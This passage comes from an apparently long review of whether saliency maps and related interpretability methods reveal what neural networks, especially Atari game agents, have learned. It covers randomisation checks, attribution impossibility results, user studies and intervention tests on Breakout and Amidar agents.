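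This defends the method but doesn't help anyone infer what a network has learned. If a trained network and a random one both give a bright digit, an observer can't use it to tell which network she has, even if both maps are perfectly accurate. Pong has the same problem, because the ball and the paddles are nearly everything on the screen. A version of Breakout with a second ball that never affects the game would be closer to the espresso and the baboon, because nothing would make a random network's map highlight the ball that affects the game over the other one.

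Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed a conflict between two ways of evaluating maps. They replaced the 30 regions that a map ranked highest with blurred copies, one after another, and measured how far the network's output fell, averaging over 1,000 photographs. By this measure guided backpropagation clearly did better than the plain gradient, which is the reverse of the order under randomisation. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each unit's inputs. (Several of the researchers had helped to invent that method, which also does poorly under randomisation.)

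They give two reasons for the conflict. One is that the randomisation test favours noisy methods. It gives the best score to the method whose maps change most when the weights change, so a method that produced random noise would score extremely well. Gradients of deep networks are rather noisy, so part of their good score may be unrelated to what the network learned.

The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Very active units also tend to stay influential. According to a theorem by Binder and colleagues, if every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as every unit in another group of the same size, random weights will give the less active group the larger positive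 contribution at most about 3 per cent of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

This explains well why maps stay similar in the early stages of randomisation. It doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gave Adebayo and colleagues nearly the same map after they had randomised every layer. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a map at all, and object only to using it to rank methods that pass. They also admit that their own blurring test feeds the network partly implausible images and gives different results for different alterations.

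### Different networks with the same map

Randomisation compares a trained network with one that has learned nothing. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a certain family of methods, networks that behave differently can have the same map, and that this makes some inferences from the map no better than guessing.

The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which bases a feature's score on the model's output with different sets of features present. Both are complete, meaning that the scores of all the features add up to

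f(x) − average of f over the baseline

where f(x) is the network's output for this input and the baseline is one or more reference inputs, such as a black image. Both are also linear. If the model is just a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a network's only input is the brightness of one pixel, currently 0.9, and the baseline is 0. Completeness alone then fixes the pixel's score at f(0.9) − f(0). Three networks could all output 0 at brightness 0 and 2 at brightness 0.9. The first network's output rises steadily, the second's reaches 3 at brightness 0.5 and then falls, and the third's reaches 2 at brightness 0.5 and stays there. The pixel's score is 2 in all three, but making the pixel slightly brighter would raise the first network's output, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged.

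The theorem extends this to many features. For any two kinds of behaviour near an input, a network with one kind can have the same score for the feature as a network with the other. Suppose a researcher uses the score to decide whether a network responds to small changes in a pixel. If her rule is guaranteed to identify a responsive network at least 80 per cent of the time, it can be guaranteed to identify an unresponsive one at most 20 per cent of the time. She could do equally well by ignoring the map and answering "responsive" at random 80 per cent of the time.

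This result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes of interest. It also assumes that the network comes from a class rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size do. The theorem does not hold for linear models, where most methods give the right answer.

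The theorem is about the worst case, so the methods might still work on the networks that training tends to produce. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and compared the scores with what happened when they changed a feature by up to a tenth of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were also close to guessing on images. The image result may not apply to claims about agents, because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature and those claims usually concern whole objects.

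*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the theorem too broadly, as showing that no attribution method meets certain intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. The theorem does not cover blurring or attention, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. They also show that a researcher can always answer such questions by changing the input many times and recording the output, though the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example, about 20,000 trials are enough to detect sensitivity to ten pixels with over 90 per cent reliability. Even then, the researcher would know how the output responds to the pixels but not which concept they stand for.

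*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns networks that have learned to do the same job equally well. It claims, with a computer-checked proof, that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it ranks every pair). In Breakout, for example, the score rises as bricks disappear, so an agent could estimate value from the score digits or from the wall of bricks. If one training run produces an agent that relies mainly on the digits and another produces one that relies mainly on the wall, a single ranking for both must be wrong about one of them, and a ranking that is right about each must change from run to run. A map made from one agent is therefore weak evidence about what agents of that design learn in general.

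### Do methods that look inside the network escape?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers often can't avoid these problems by examining a network's internal activity instead of relating its inputs to its outputs, as saliency maps do. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

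The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language network, after replacing all its weights with random ones. The network received 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. Some patterns of activity in its layers correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. This mistake is easy to fix by correcting for the number of patterns tested, but the correction was deliberately omitted. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activity, could also tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, and this result is harder to dismiss.

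A probe can do this because a random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. Each word still produces its own pattern of activity, and a probe can learn which patterns go with bad reviews. A probe that beats guessing therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything about sentiment. It should instead be compared with probes on random networks, and the paper made that comparison 100 times for each of three tasks.

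For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still encode sentiment, and its later layers did show a trend in that direction. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers remained clearly better than the random networks. The last task used a different language network, Pythia-160m, and tested whether a probe could read the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained network's final layers held distinctly more information about location than those of networks with the same trained word representations but random layers above them. However, much of the apparent knowledge of geography was already in those word representations.

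*Dead Salmons* also reports results for two more ambitious techniques. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, and people then try to label those features. Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable features in transformers, the usual kind of language network, that had random weights. As with probes, part of the reason may be that the input text is meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. A circuit search looks for a small part of a network that can produce some behaviour by itself. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits and algorithms that accounted for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

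One reply is that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. Researchers have, for instance, limited how complicated a probe may be, so that it can't learn the task itself. *Dead Salmons* answers that such fixes are mostly statistical precautions introduced one at a time, and that it would be better to apply them everywhere. Some recent work builds them in. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a method that interprets a model's neurons only if two null checks have passed. *Dead Salmons* does not apply its framework to exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. A researcher who only wants ideas about an agent can use an uncorrected map without making a statistical mistake.

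### When the random network gives a different answer

*Dead Salmons* sorts the failures into four kinds, and comparison with a random network deals with only some of them. All four could affect the claim that a Seaquest agent has learned to attend to its oxygen:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance features of the sample, such as the two frames that Nikulin and colleagues printed.
- Misspecification: none of the explanations under consideration fits well, perhaps because the network uses categories for which people have no words.
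- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as the gauge and the clock do.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher measures one thing, such as an attention weight, and reports another, such as an understanding of air.

Larger samples and proper corrections reduce the first problem, and null models expose much of the last. But suppose somebody made the Seaquest map again with a random network and the oxygen bar stayed dark. That would be good evidence that training made the bar matter, but it wouldn't show whether the network uses the bar as a gauge or as a clock, because a trained network might have learned either.

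The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, as with the gauge and the clock. This mainly affects saliency maps, probes and autoencoders. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour on their own. This mainly affects methods that disable parts of the network to see which ones matter.

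A small example from the paper shows how overdetermination works. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher hypothesizes that only certain units matter and tests this by fixing the others at 0.

| Units kept | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 | X = 0, but A set to 1 | X = 0, but B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
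| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"A only" and "B only" both match the full network's ordinary behaviour perfectly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because they are equally simple and the network treats A and B identically. The tests in the last two columns rule out both. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but "B only" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A only" in the same way.

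The same arrangement can make a saliency map misleadingly dark. Suppose A and B each respond to a different part of the screen, and either part is enough to make a submarine surface. Blurring only one part doesn't change the output, because the other still makes the submarine surface, so the map shows zero saliency for both. An observer would conclude that the agent ignores the two parts it relies on. Blurring both at once would reveal the mistake, but someone has to think to try it. In larger networks, a second route may operate only in some situations, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the routes.

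## Do people see in a saliency map what they already expect?

People still have to interpret a saliency map, even one that depends on what the network has learned. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people start by assuming a system decides as they would, then compare its saliency map with the one they would have drawn. They tested this on photographs. Other researchers have tested whether maps help people predict a system's behavior or catch its mistakes.

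### The map a reader would have drawn

Participants saw 89 photographs, each with two labels, and guessed which label an image classifier had chosen. The classifier had mislabeled 59 of them. One label was correct, and the other was the classifier's mistake or, if it had made none, a label it could easily confuse with the correct one. Forty-one people guessed without a saliency map and 46 with one. Separate groups outlined the parts of each photograph that mattered for a label, 65 people for the correct label and 72 for the other.

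The theory applies Bayes' theorem to the reader. The prior for each label is the share of people who picked it without a map. The likelihood of a map e, given a label c and a photograph x, is

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

where the similarity, from 0 to 1, is between the map and the average drawing for label c. The number λ, fitted to the data, sets how quickly a map loses its pull as it departs from the drawing.

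One of the photographs had the labels "toaster" and "quill". Suppose 70 per cent of people expect "toaster", and the map has a similarity of 0.3 to the toaster drawings and 0.7 to the quill drawings (these numbers are invented). If λ is 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 30 to 76 per cent.

Without maps, participants expected the classifier to choose the correct label in 73 per cent of trials, but it had done so for only a third of these photographs. With maps, their guesses matched the classifier's choice more often when the classifier was wrong, by 14 percentage points, and less often when it was right, by about 3 points. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people guessed worse with the map. The theory's predictions for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses. The prior accounts for some of that correlation,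 but the full theory did significantly better than the prior alone.

This is good evidence that readers' expectations affect what they infer, but weaker evidence that readers compare the map with what they would have drawn. The drawings and the guesses came from different people, so nobody observed a reader comparing a map with her own drawing. Yang, Folke and Shafto also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the correct label, because their drawings were too far from the consensus.

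On this theory, a reader who expects "toaster" changes her mind if the map looks like the one she imagines for "quill", so people don't simply see what they expect. But she can only choose among explanations for which she can imagine a map. A reader explaining why she surfaced for air in Seaquest would mark the oxygen bar, so if she judges the network's map by what she would have marked, she will favour the idea that the network tracks how much air is left. Few people would imagine a network that responds to a colour change in one patch of the bar. This example extends the theory from photographs to games, which the experiment did not test.

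### Predicting what a system will do

If maps correct mistaken expectations, they should help people predict a system's output, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Leavitt and Morcos report that maps did not improve people's predictions in a study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2017), which used a system that answers questions about pictures. Leavitt and Morcos also cite Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), who found that maps helped people only a little in predicting a network's output for new images.

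The broadest survey of such work, Müller's *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024), covers 68 user studies, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. Maps improved some aspect of performance in 26 of these 47 studies, made no difference to some aspect in 33, and worsened some aspect in 14. The counts overlap because one study can report several outcomes. Müller warns against reading much into them, since they don't show how large or consistent an effect was, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

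The task explains part of the variation. Colin and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which people had to predict a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier relied on a bias in the images, and when people had to learn how it told two similar kinds of leaf apart. They did not help with two similar species of fox that the classifier often confused. Müller's explanation is that a map shows where a system attends but not what it does with the information there. This is also why a map can't distinguish the gauge from the clock in Seaquest.

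Greydanus and colleagues found that saliency maps helped people judge Atari agents. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the Breakout screen, which encoded the move an expert agent would probably make, and trained one agent to copy the expert with these hints. They trained a second agent the same way but gave its hint pixels random values, so it had to use the game itself. The two agents played almost identically. Thirty-one students watched both, first without saliency maps and then with them, and said which agent had the more robust strategy.

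| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with real hints | 15 | 8 |
| Agent trained with random hints | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Before seeing the maps, 21 students thought that the agent with real hints relied mainly on the ball. Afterwards, 21 said that it relied on the hint pixels. The maps corrected a natural but mistaken expectation.

The evidence that the maps improved judgements of robustness is weaker. Every student saw the clips without maps first, so the effect of the maps can't be separated from the effect of a second viewing. At the end, 26 students chose an agent, splitting 18 to 8. If they had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers had also planted the fault where a map could highlight it, and faults that nobody planted may be harder to find. They didn't ask the students what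 either agent had learned about the ball.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested understanding of an agent more directly. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple strategy game and recruited 124 people with no training in AI. Participants predicted 14 times which of four objects the agent would attack, and saw its choice after each prediction. One group also saw saliency maps after each choice. Another saw bars showing what kinds of reward the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

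The group that saw both maps and bars gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither. Participants who saw maps, with or without bars, scored somewhat higher than those who didn't, but a difference at least that large would arise about 9 per cent of the time if maps had no effect. For the bars, the figure was about 1 per cent.

Predictions didn't improve over the session in any group. At one point, 77 per cent of participants failed to predict that the agent would attack a fort instead of a tank that was threatening a friendly object. Many had expected it to attack the tank because the tank was weak or endangered an ally, as a human player might. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group did worse than random guessing. At three other points, participants given both kinds of explanation predicted worst and those given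 neither predicted best. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the team's longer report, adds that the combined explanation imposed a disproportionately high mental load.

The instructions may have affected how people read the maps. Anderson and colleagues told participants that a map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which invites them to treat the agent as a person looking at things. The highest-scoring description begins by saying that the agent was "worried about damaging its allies". Scores depended on whether a description mentioned concepts from the researchers' own list, so a participant could score highly without separating what the agent computes from what a person in its place would feel.

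Iyer and colleagues asked people to judge whether object maps belonged to a Pac-Man clip they had just watched, and to predict Pac-Man's next move. Accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second, and the researchers concluded that people could link the maps to the game. But an object map shows where the ghosts and pellets are, so a person could match it to a clip by their positions without understanding the agent.

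### Agreeing with a wrong answer

In the HIVE study (2022), Kim and colleagues found that participants shown saliency maps tended to accept the system's incorrect predictions. Müller suggests this happened because the maps looked almost the same for correct and incorrect predictions. In another HIVE task, participants saw a picture with four maps, one for each class the system was considering, and had to choose one. The classes were unnamed, so participants had to rely on the maps. They did better than random guessing overall, though not with every combination of mapping method and correct or incorrect prediction.

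Other studies in Müller's review support this. When a map highlights informative parts of a picture, people tend to infer that the system is right, which can lead them to agree with it even when it is wrong. Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that maps helped doctors diagnose a disease when it was present, but also led them to diagnose it in some healthy patients. In a study by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more often with the system's low-confidence predictions and less often with its high-confidence ones.

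These findings fit the theory that readers compare a saliency map with their own idea of where to look. If the bright region is where a person would have looked, the system can seem to have worked as a person would, even though the region may be bright for another reason, such as a mapping method that brightens edges. Chu and colleagues asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces with the help of a system and its maps, and distorting the maps did not change their accuracy. This suggests that some readers make little use of a map's details.

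### What readers like and what helps them

People can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduces a scale for how predictable a system seems to its users, and the results suggest that this is distinct from how well they can predict it. Seemingly minor choices about how to draw an explanation also affected how people perceived it.

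Several recent studies still rely heavily on readers' impressions. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the relevant parts of paintings and then ranked seven saliency maps. Participants in the *MorphoSHAP* (2026) user study were told to prefer maps that "accurately identified relevant pixels", although they could not know which pixels were relevant to the network. A map that matches readers' expectations can win such a comparison even if it misrepresents the network.

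*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses a better task. Its 200 participants had to work out from a map alone which object a system was focusing on, and rated the map only after learning the answer. This task can show whether a map points to the right object, but not what the system has learned about that object.

*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) did find a benefit. Its system answers questions about documents and draws a rectangle around the place where it found the answer. Participants could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and could often recover the correct answer from the explanation alone. They also said they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong, though this is only self-report. The rectangle lets readers check an answer by reading the text inside it. Müller cites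 Fok and Weld's similar proposal that explanations help people only to the extent that they make a system's output easier to verify. A saliency map that highlights the ball in Breakout doesn't let anyone verify that the agent has learned to aim.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that saliency maps can show people where a system gets its information, but much less evidence that they help people understand how the system uses it. Part of the difficulty is that researchers still don't agree on what saliency maps are for, as Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*.

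### Two doctors and one set of tests

Readers of a paper may also respond to whether the explanation came before or after the map. In *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023) gave 101 people a story about a patient and two doctors. One doctor hears the symptoms, diagnoses Ebrosis, and correctly predicts which three of 20 routine tests will be positive. The other hears the same symptoms but sees the test results before diagnosing a different disease, Morinus. Participants rated how probable each diagnosis was and how reliable each doctor was.

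Participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, and the difference was statistically clear. The difference in their probability ratings for the two diagnoses was less certain, since it was significant on one standard test (p = 0.019) but not on another (p = 0.068). When participants explained their probability ratings, 29 favoured the predicted diagnosis, 13 favoured the accommodated one and 59 had no preference. Many of the 59 pointed out that both doctors had the same evidence. It is unclear how many of them thought the prediction was irrelevant and how many overlooked it.

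Of the 29 who favoured the prediction, 25 said it reflected well on the doctor, for instance by showing expertise. This is close to Maher's argument that a successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method. Of the 13 who disagreed, nine preferred a diagnosis based on known results, and six suspected the predicting doctor of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. One of them trusted the other doctor because he was "not seeking to confirm a conclusion" he had already drawn.

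The experiment tentatively supports the idea that people trust explanations stated in advance more than those built afterwards. But the effect was small, and most participants showed no preference in their explanations. Strittmatter and colleagues note that putting both doctors in one story may have reduced the difference, because the successful prediction could make the same test results look more convincing for the second doctor too. If readers of papers on agents are similar, many won't discount an explanation just because somebody built it to fit the map.

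### From readers to researchers

None of these experiments shows that researchers who publish claims about agents read their own maps in a biased way. Leavitt and Morcos argue that looking at visualisations can serve as "a Rorschach test for a researcher", reinforcing existing biases, but they did not test this. Most participants in the studies of maps were laypeople, and only four of the 68 studies in Müller's review used AI experts.

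The little evidence about experts suggests that training doesn't remove the problem. Balayn and colleagues (2022) studied people looking for faults in image classifiers. Some AI experts found an apparent fault in a few examples and then stopped looking for others, which Müller describes as confirmation bias. Participants also tended to assume that highlighted features were relevant if the image was classified correctly and irrelevant if it was misclassified. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, AI experts gained no more from maps than laypeople did in a simple classification task.

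This makes it plausible that researchers interpret maps of agents in similar ways. Unlike the participants, though, researchers know how the network works, can make as many maps as they like, and have months to think about them. They also choose which frames to publish and may want a striking result. These differences could make their interpretations better or worse. To test this directly, one could give researchers maps presented as coming from one agent, secretly include some from another, and compare their explanations. None of the tasks in Müller's review resembles this.

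Some maps have also surprised the people who made them. Greydanus and colleagues first thought that their Pong agent lured its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed the ball at the top. The maps made them doubt this, because the agent seemed to attend to little besides its own paddle. They had also expected possible tunnel sites in Breakout to be bright from early in the game, but the chosen site lit up suddenly and stayed bright until the tunnel was finished. In both cases they built a new explanation after seeing the maps. They suggested that the Pong agent had learned a precise series of moves that reliably won a point, and they said that the Breakout agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode".

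## What happened when claims read off saliency maps were tested?

Only three of the 46 claims in the survey by Atrey and colleagues came with any further evidence, so the researchers ran their own tests. They watched a trained agent play many games alongside its saliency maps, noted behaviour that was "atypical, interesting or popular", and wrote down an ad hoc explanation for each pattern. They then changed the game and checked whether the maps changed as each explanation implied.

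Atrey and colleagues trained one agent on Breakout and another on Amidar, in which the player tries to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. They used A2C, a standard method in which one network learns both a policy and a value estimate, and trained for 40 million iterations with the default settings. For the tests they used Toybox, a rewritten version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set any part of the hidden state, such as the position of a brick, and then draws the frame. Unlike blurred frames, each altered frame is therefore one that the game program can draw. The team made Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency maps of the altered states, and measured an object's saliency as the average within a box around it.

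They reasoned that a network's weights stay fixed after training, so if a bright patch reflects a learned representation of some concept, the patch should stay bright wherever the experimenter puts that concept.

### The tunnel in Breakout

A Breakout player who opens a tunnel through the bricks scores quickly, because the ball then bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall. Strong agents often dig tunnels, and people often say the agents aim at them. In the frame Atrey and colleagues chose, the saliency map was bright on the gap in the bricks. They hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moved its paddle to hit the ball towards it.

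They slid the wall of bricks sideways by various distances. If the hypothesis was right, the tunnel's saliency should have stayed about the same. Instead it fell when they moved the wall left and rose when they moved it right. The paddle was on the right in the original frame, so its distance from the tunnel might have caused the difference. To check this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. They also reflected the bricks alone, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. Reflecting all three keeps the distances between them the same, but the saliency around the tunnel still changed. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

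They report these results only as graphs, without a statistical test, so it is hard to say how large the change was. It also matters which claim the result counts against. Suppose there are three possibilities, with invented probabilities:

| What the network has learned | Before the test | Chance that saliency changes when the tunnel moves | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| To recognise tunnels anywhere in the wall | 40% | 10% | 8% |
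| To recognise a tunnel in the usual place | 30% | 80% | 46% |
| To treat that part of the screen as important, tunnel or not | 30% | 80% | 46% |

The test counts against the general claim about tunnels, but it doesn't help choose between the other two possibilities. An agent that usually digs in the same place gets little practice with tunnels elsewhere, so a representation limited to that place would be natural. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Breakout agent's value map lit up on the far left of the wall within 20 frames and stayed bright there for the next 70. Filling in the gap with bricks, without moving anything, would help separate the two remaining possibilities.

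Another objection is that a network doesn't have to treat a shifted scene like the original. Convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, but the layers above them have separate weights for each location. The test relies on the assumption that the network treats both scenes as the same situation, as a person would. This is fair when the claim is about "tunnels", since a tunnel is still a tunnel when it is moved, but it would be unfair for a more modest claim that doesn't cover shifted scenes.

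Later experiments with other agents show that small shifts can affect play as well as saliency. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) moved the protective shields in Space Invaders to the right by one or three pixels, a change that people often don't notice. A deep Q-network (DQN) scored 4,173 in the original game, 1,314 after a one-pixel shift and 475 after a three-pixel shift. An agent trained with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, scored 1,406, 1,533 and 1,158 in the same three conditions. Networks therefore differ a lot in how closely what they have learned is tied to exact locations, and neither result could be assumed in advance.

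The tunnel hypothesis also implies that the agent aims the ball at tunnels, which Atrey and colleagues did not test in this case. They measured the saliency of the moved tunnel but don't report whether the agent hit the ball towards it. If it did, it would be reasonable to say that the agent aims at tunnels, even though the saliency map had changed.

### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the saliency map was almost always bright on the player's character, and often just as bright on the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues thought of two explanations for the bright score. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward or, since Amidar is deterministic, it might have learned something like a lookup table from scores to actions. They tested the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board, and so follows similar paths from game to game.

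They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- Reset: the score returned to 0 every 5 to 20 timesteps.
- Random: the score changed to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 timesteps.
- Fixed: the score stayed at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- Decreasing: the score started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 points at every timestep.

They recorded the agent's total reward and the saliency of the score over the first 1,000 timesteps, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes altered the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score stayed close to what it was in the original game. Someone looking only at the score's saliency would have seen little difference between an agent that was playing well and one that was failing.

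They calculated how far the reward and the saliency each differed at each timestep from their values in the original game, then correlated the two differences.

| Change to the score | Object saliency: correlation (p-value) | Perturbation saliency: correlation (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0.27 (below 0.001) | −0.10 (0.002) |
| Random | 0.14 (below 0.001) | −0.02 (0.49) |
| Fixed | 0.04 (0.20) | −0.02 (0.44) |
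| Decreasing | 0.12 (below 0.001) | −0.09 (0.007) |

Atrey and colleagues write that the object-saliency correlations were insignificant "for all but one intervention", but in their table only the fixed score gave an insignificant result. With Jacobian maps, the correlations for the random, fixed and decreasing scores were between 0.26 and 0.29, all with very small p-values.

This mistake matters less than it might seem, because the correlations are weak whatever their p-values. With the largest correlation for object saliency, 0.27, one difference accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation in the other. The p-values are also too small. They match what one would get by treating the 1,000 timesteps as independent observations, but successive frames are nearly identical and total reward carries over from each timestep to the next. If only one timestep in 20 added new information,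 the p-value for the reset score would be about 0.05 instead of roughly one in 10¹⁸.

The averaging method may also have produced some of the correlation. When an agent died early, the researchers kept its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero for the remaining timesteps. An early death therefore made both quantities differ from the original game, even if saliency was unrelated to how the agent played.

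Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, but their experiment also partly supports the map. The map implied that the score affected the network's output, and changing the score did affect how the agent played. Few published claims have such direct support. However, the map could not show how the agent used the score.

The experiment doesn't settle that question either. A strict lookup table would be useless with a fixed score, because the agent would look up the same entry throughout the game. The researchers single out the reset and random scores as the changes that hurt performance. If the fixed and decreasing scores really did less harm, the agent was probably not relying on a strict lookup table. But Toybox can draw a score of 3,000 above an untouched board, a combination the agent would never have seen in training. Some of the early deaths may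 therefore have been a reaction to an unfamiliar picture and not to losing the information in the score.

### The enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues also noticed that enemies seemed brighter on the saliency map when they were near the player. They hypothesised that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided collisions. Most people would probably give the same explanation, since a human player worries about the closest enemy.

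They first checked whether the pattern existed. Over 1,000 frames of one game, they recorded each enemy's saliency and its distance from the player (horizontal plus vertical). Then they moved salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again. If the hypothesis was right, saliency should have fallen as distance grew, so both sets of correlations should have been negative.

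| Enemy | Object saliency, observed | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, observed | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 (probably −0.03) | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The table's entry for enemy 2 under object saliency appears to contain a misprint. It gives a correlation of −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35, but with 1,000 frames a correlation that large would have a p-value far below 0.001. The correct value is probably −0.0298, which would fit the p-value.

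The researchers write that there was clearly no correlation between saliency and distance. This is roughly true for object saliency, except for enemy 4, but in the perturbation saliency maps all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer. The p-value for each enemy in those maps is below one in 100 million, although these p-values also count neighbouring frames as independent. So whether the pattern the researchers saw by eye was real depended on the mapping method. Where it was real, it was weak, with distance accounting for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in saliency.

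Moving the enemies made most of this pattern disappear. For enemies 2 to 5, perturbation saliency no longer fell noticeably with distance. This suggests that distance had not caused the original pattern. Perhaps enemies tended to come close at moments when the agent's choices mattered more, and the whole map was brighter then.

Enemy 1 is an exception that the paper does not discuss in its text. Its correlation under perturbation saliency shrank only from −0.20 to −0.13, with a p-value of 0.01, and its saliency fell more steeply with distance than it had in the observed data. Enemy 1 was also salient more often than the others, so the researchers had more data on it. This result is still weak evidence, because with ten such tests across the two methods, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one would have a p-value of 0.01 or less by luck. Another possible explanation is that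 a blur centred on a nearby enemy may also cover part of the player's own character.

For Jacobian saliency, the observed correlations were even weaker, from −0.06 to −0.15. The table for moved enemies lists zero for every slope, correlation and p-value. A correlation of zero would have a p-value of 1, so these entries can't be ordinary results. They may mean that the saliency did not vary.

The enemy hypothesis did worse than the score hypothesis, since the pattern that prompted it was partly absent and mostly did not persist under the intervention. But this is weaker evidence about whether the agent avoids nearby enemies because, as with the tunnel, the researchers measured saliency and not behaviour. They don't report whether the agent moved away from an enemy placed next to it. An agent can also respond to nearby enemies without its saliency rising in proportion to their closeness. For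 example, it might react only when an enemy is in the same passage, which the total distance would describe badly.

### How far do the three results reach?

Atrey and colleagues conclude from these tests that saliency maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships between semantic concepts and agent behavior". This conclusion is well supported as a warning against relying on maps alone. In all three cases, a reasonable person could have looked at the maps and published the explanation, but the tests did not fully confirm any of the explanations.

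Three cases give a poor estimate of how often such explanations are wrong. The researchers used one network design and one training method on two games, and say they chose the model arbitrarily because they wanted to demonstrate a way of testing. They also wrote the hypotheses themselves. The tunnel claim is popular, but nobody else had published and defended the other two. A more careful author might have claimed only that the score affects the agent's play, and that claim would have passed the test.

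Agents trained on the same game can also differ in what they respond to. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on a version of Amidar in which the enemies look like pigs. The change did not hurt the PPO agent, which scored 1,052 with ordinary enemies and 1,313 with pigs, but the score of an agent trained with i-DQN, a newer variant of DQN, fell from 666 to 70. A finding about enemies from one Amidar agent may therefore not hold for another.

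### Three published claims with tests

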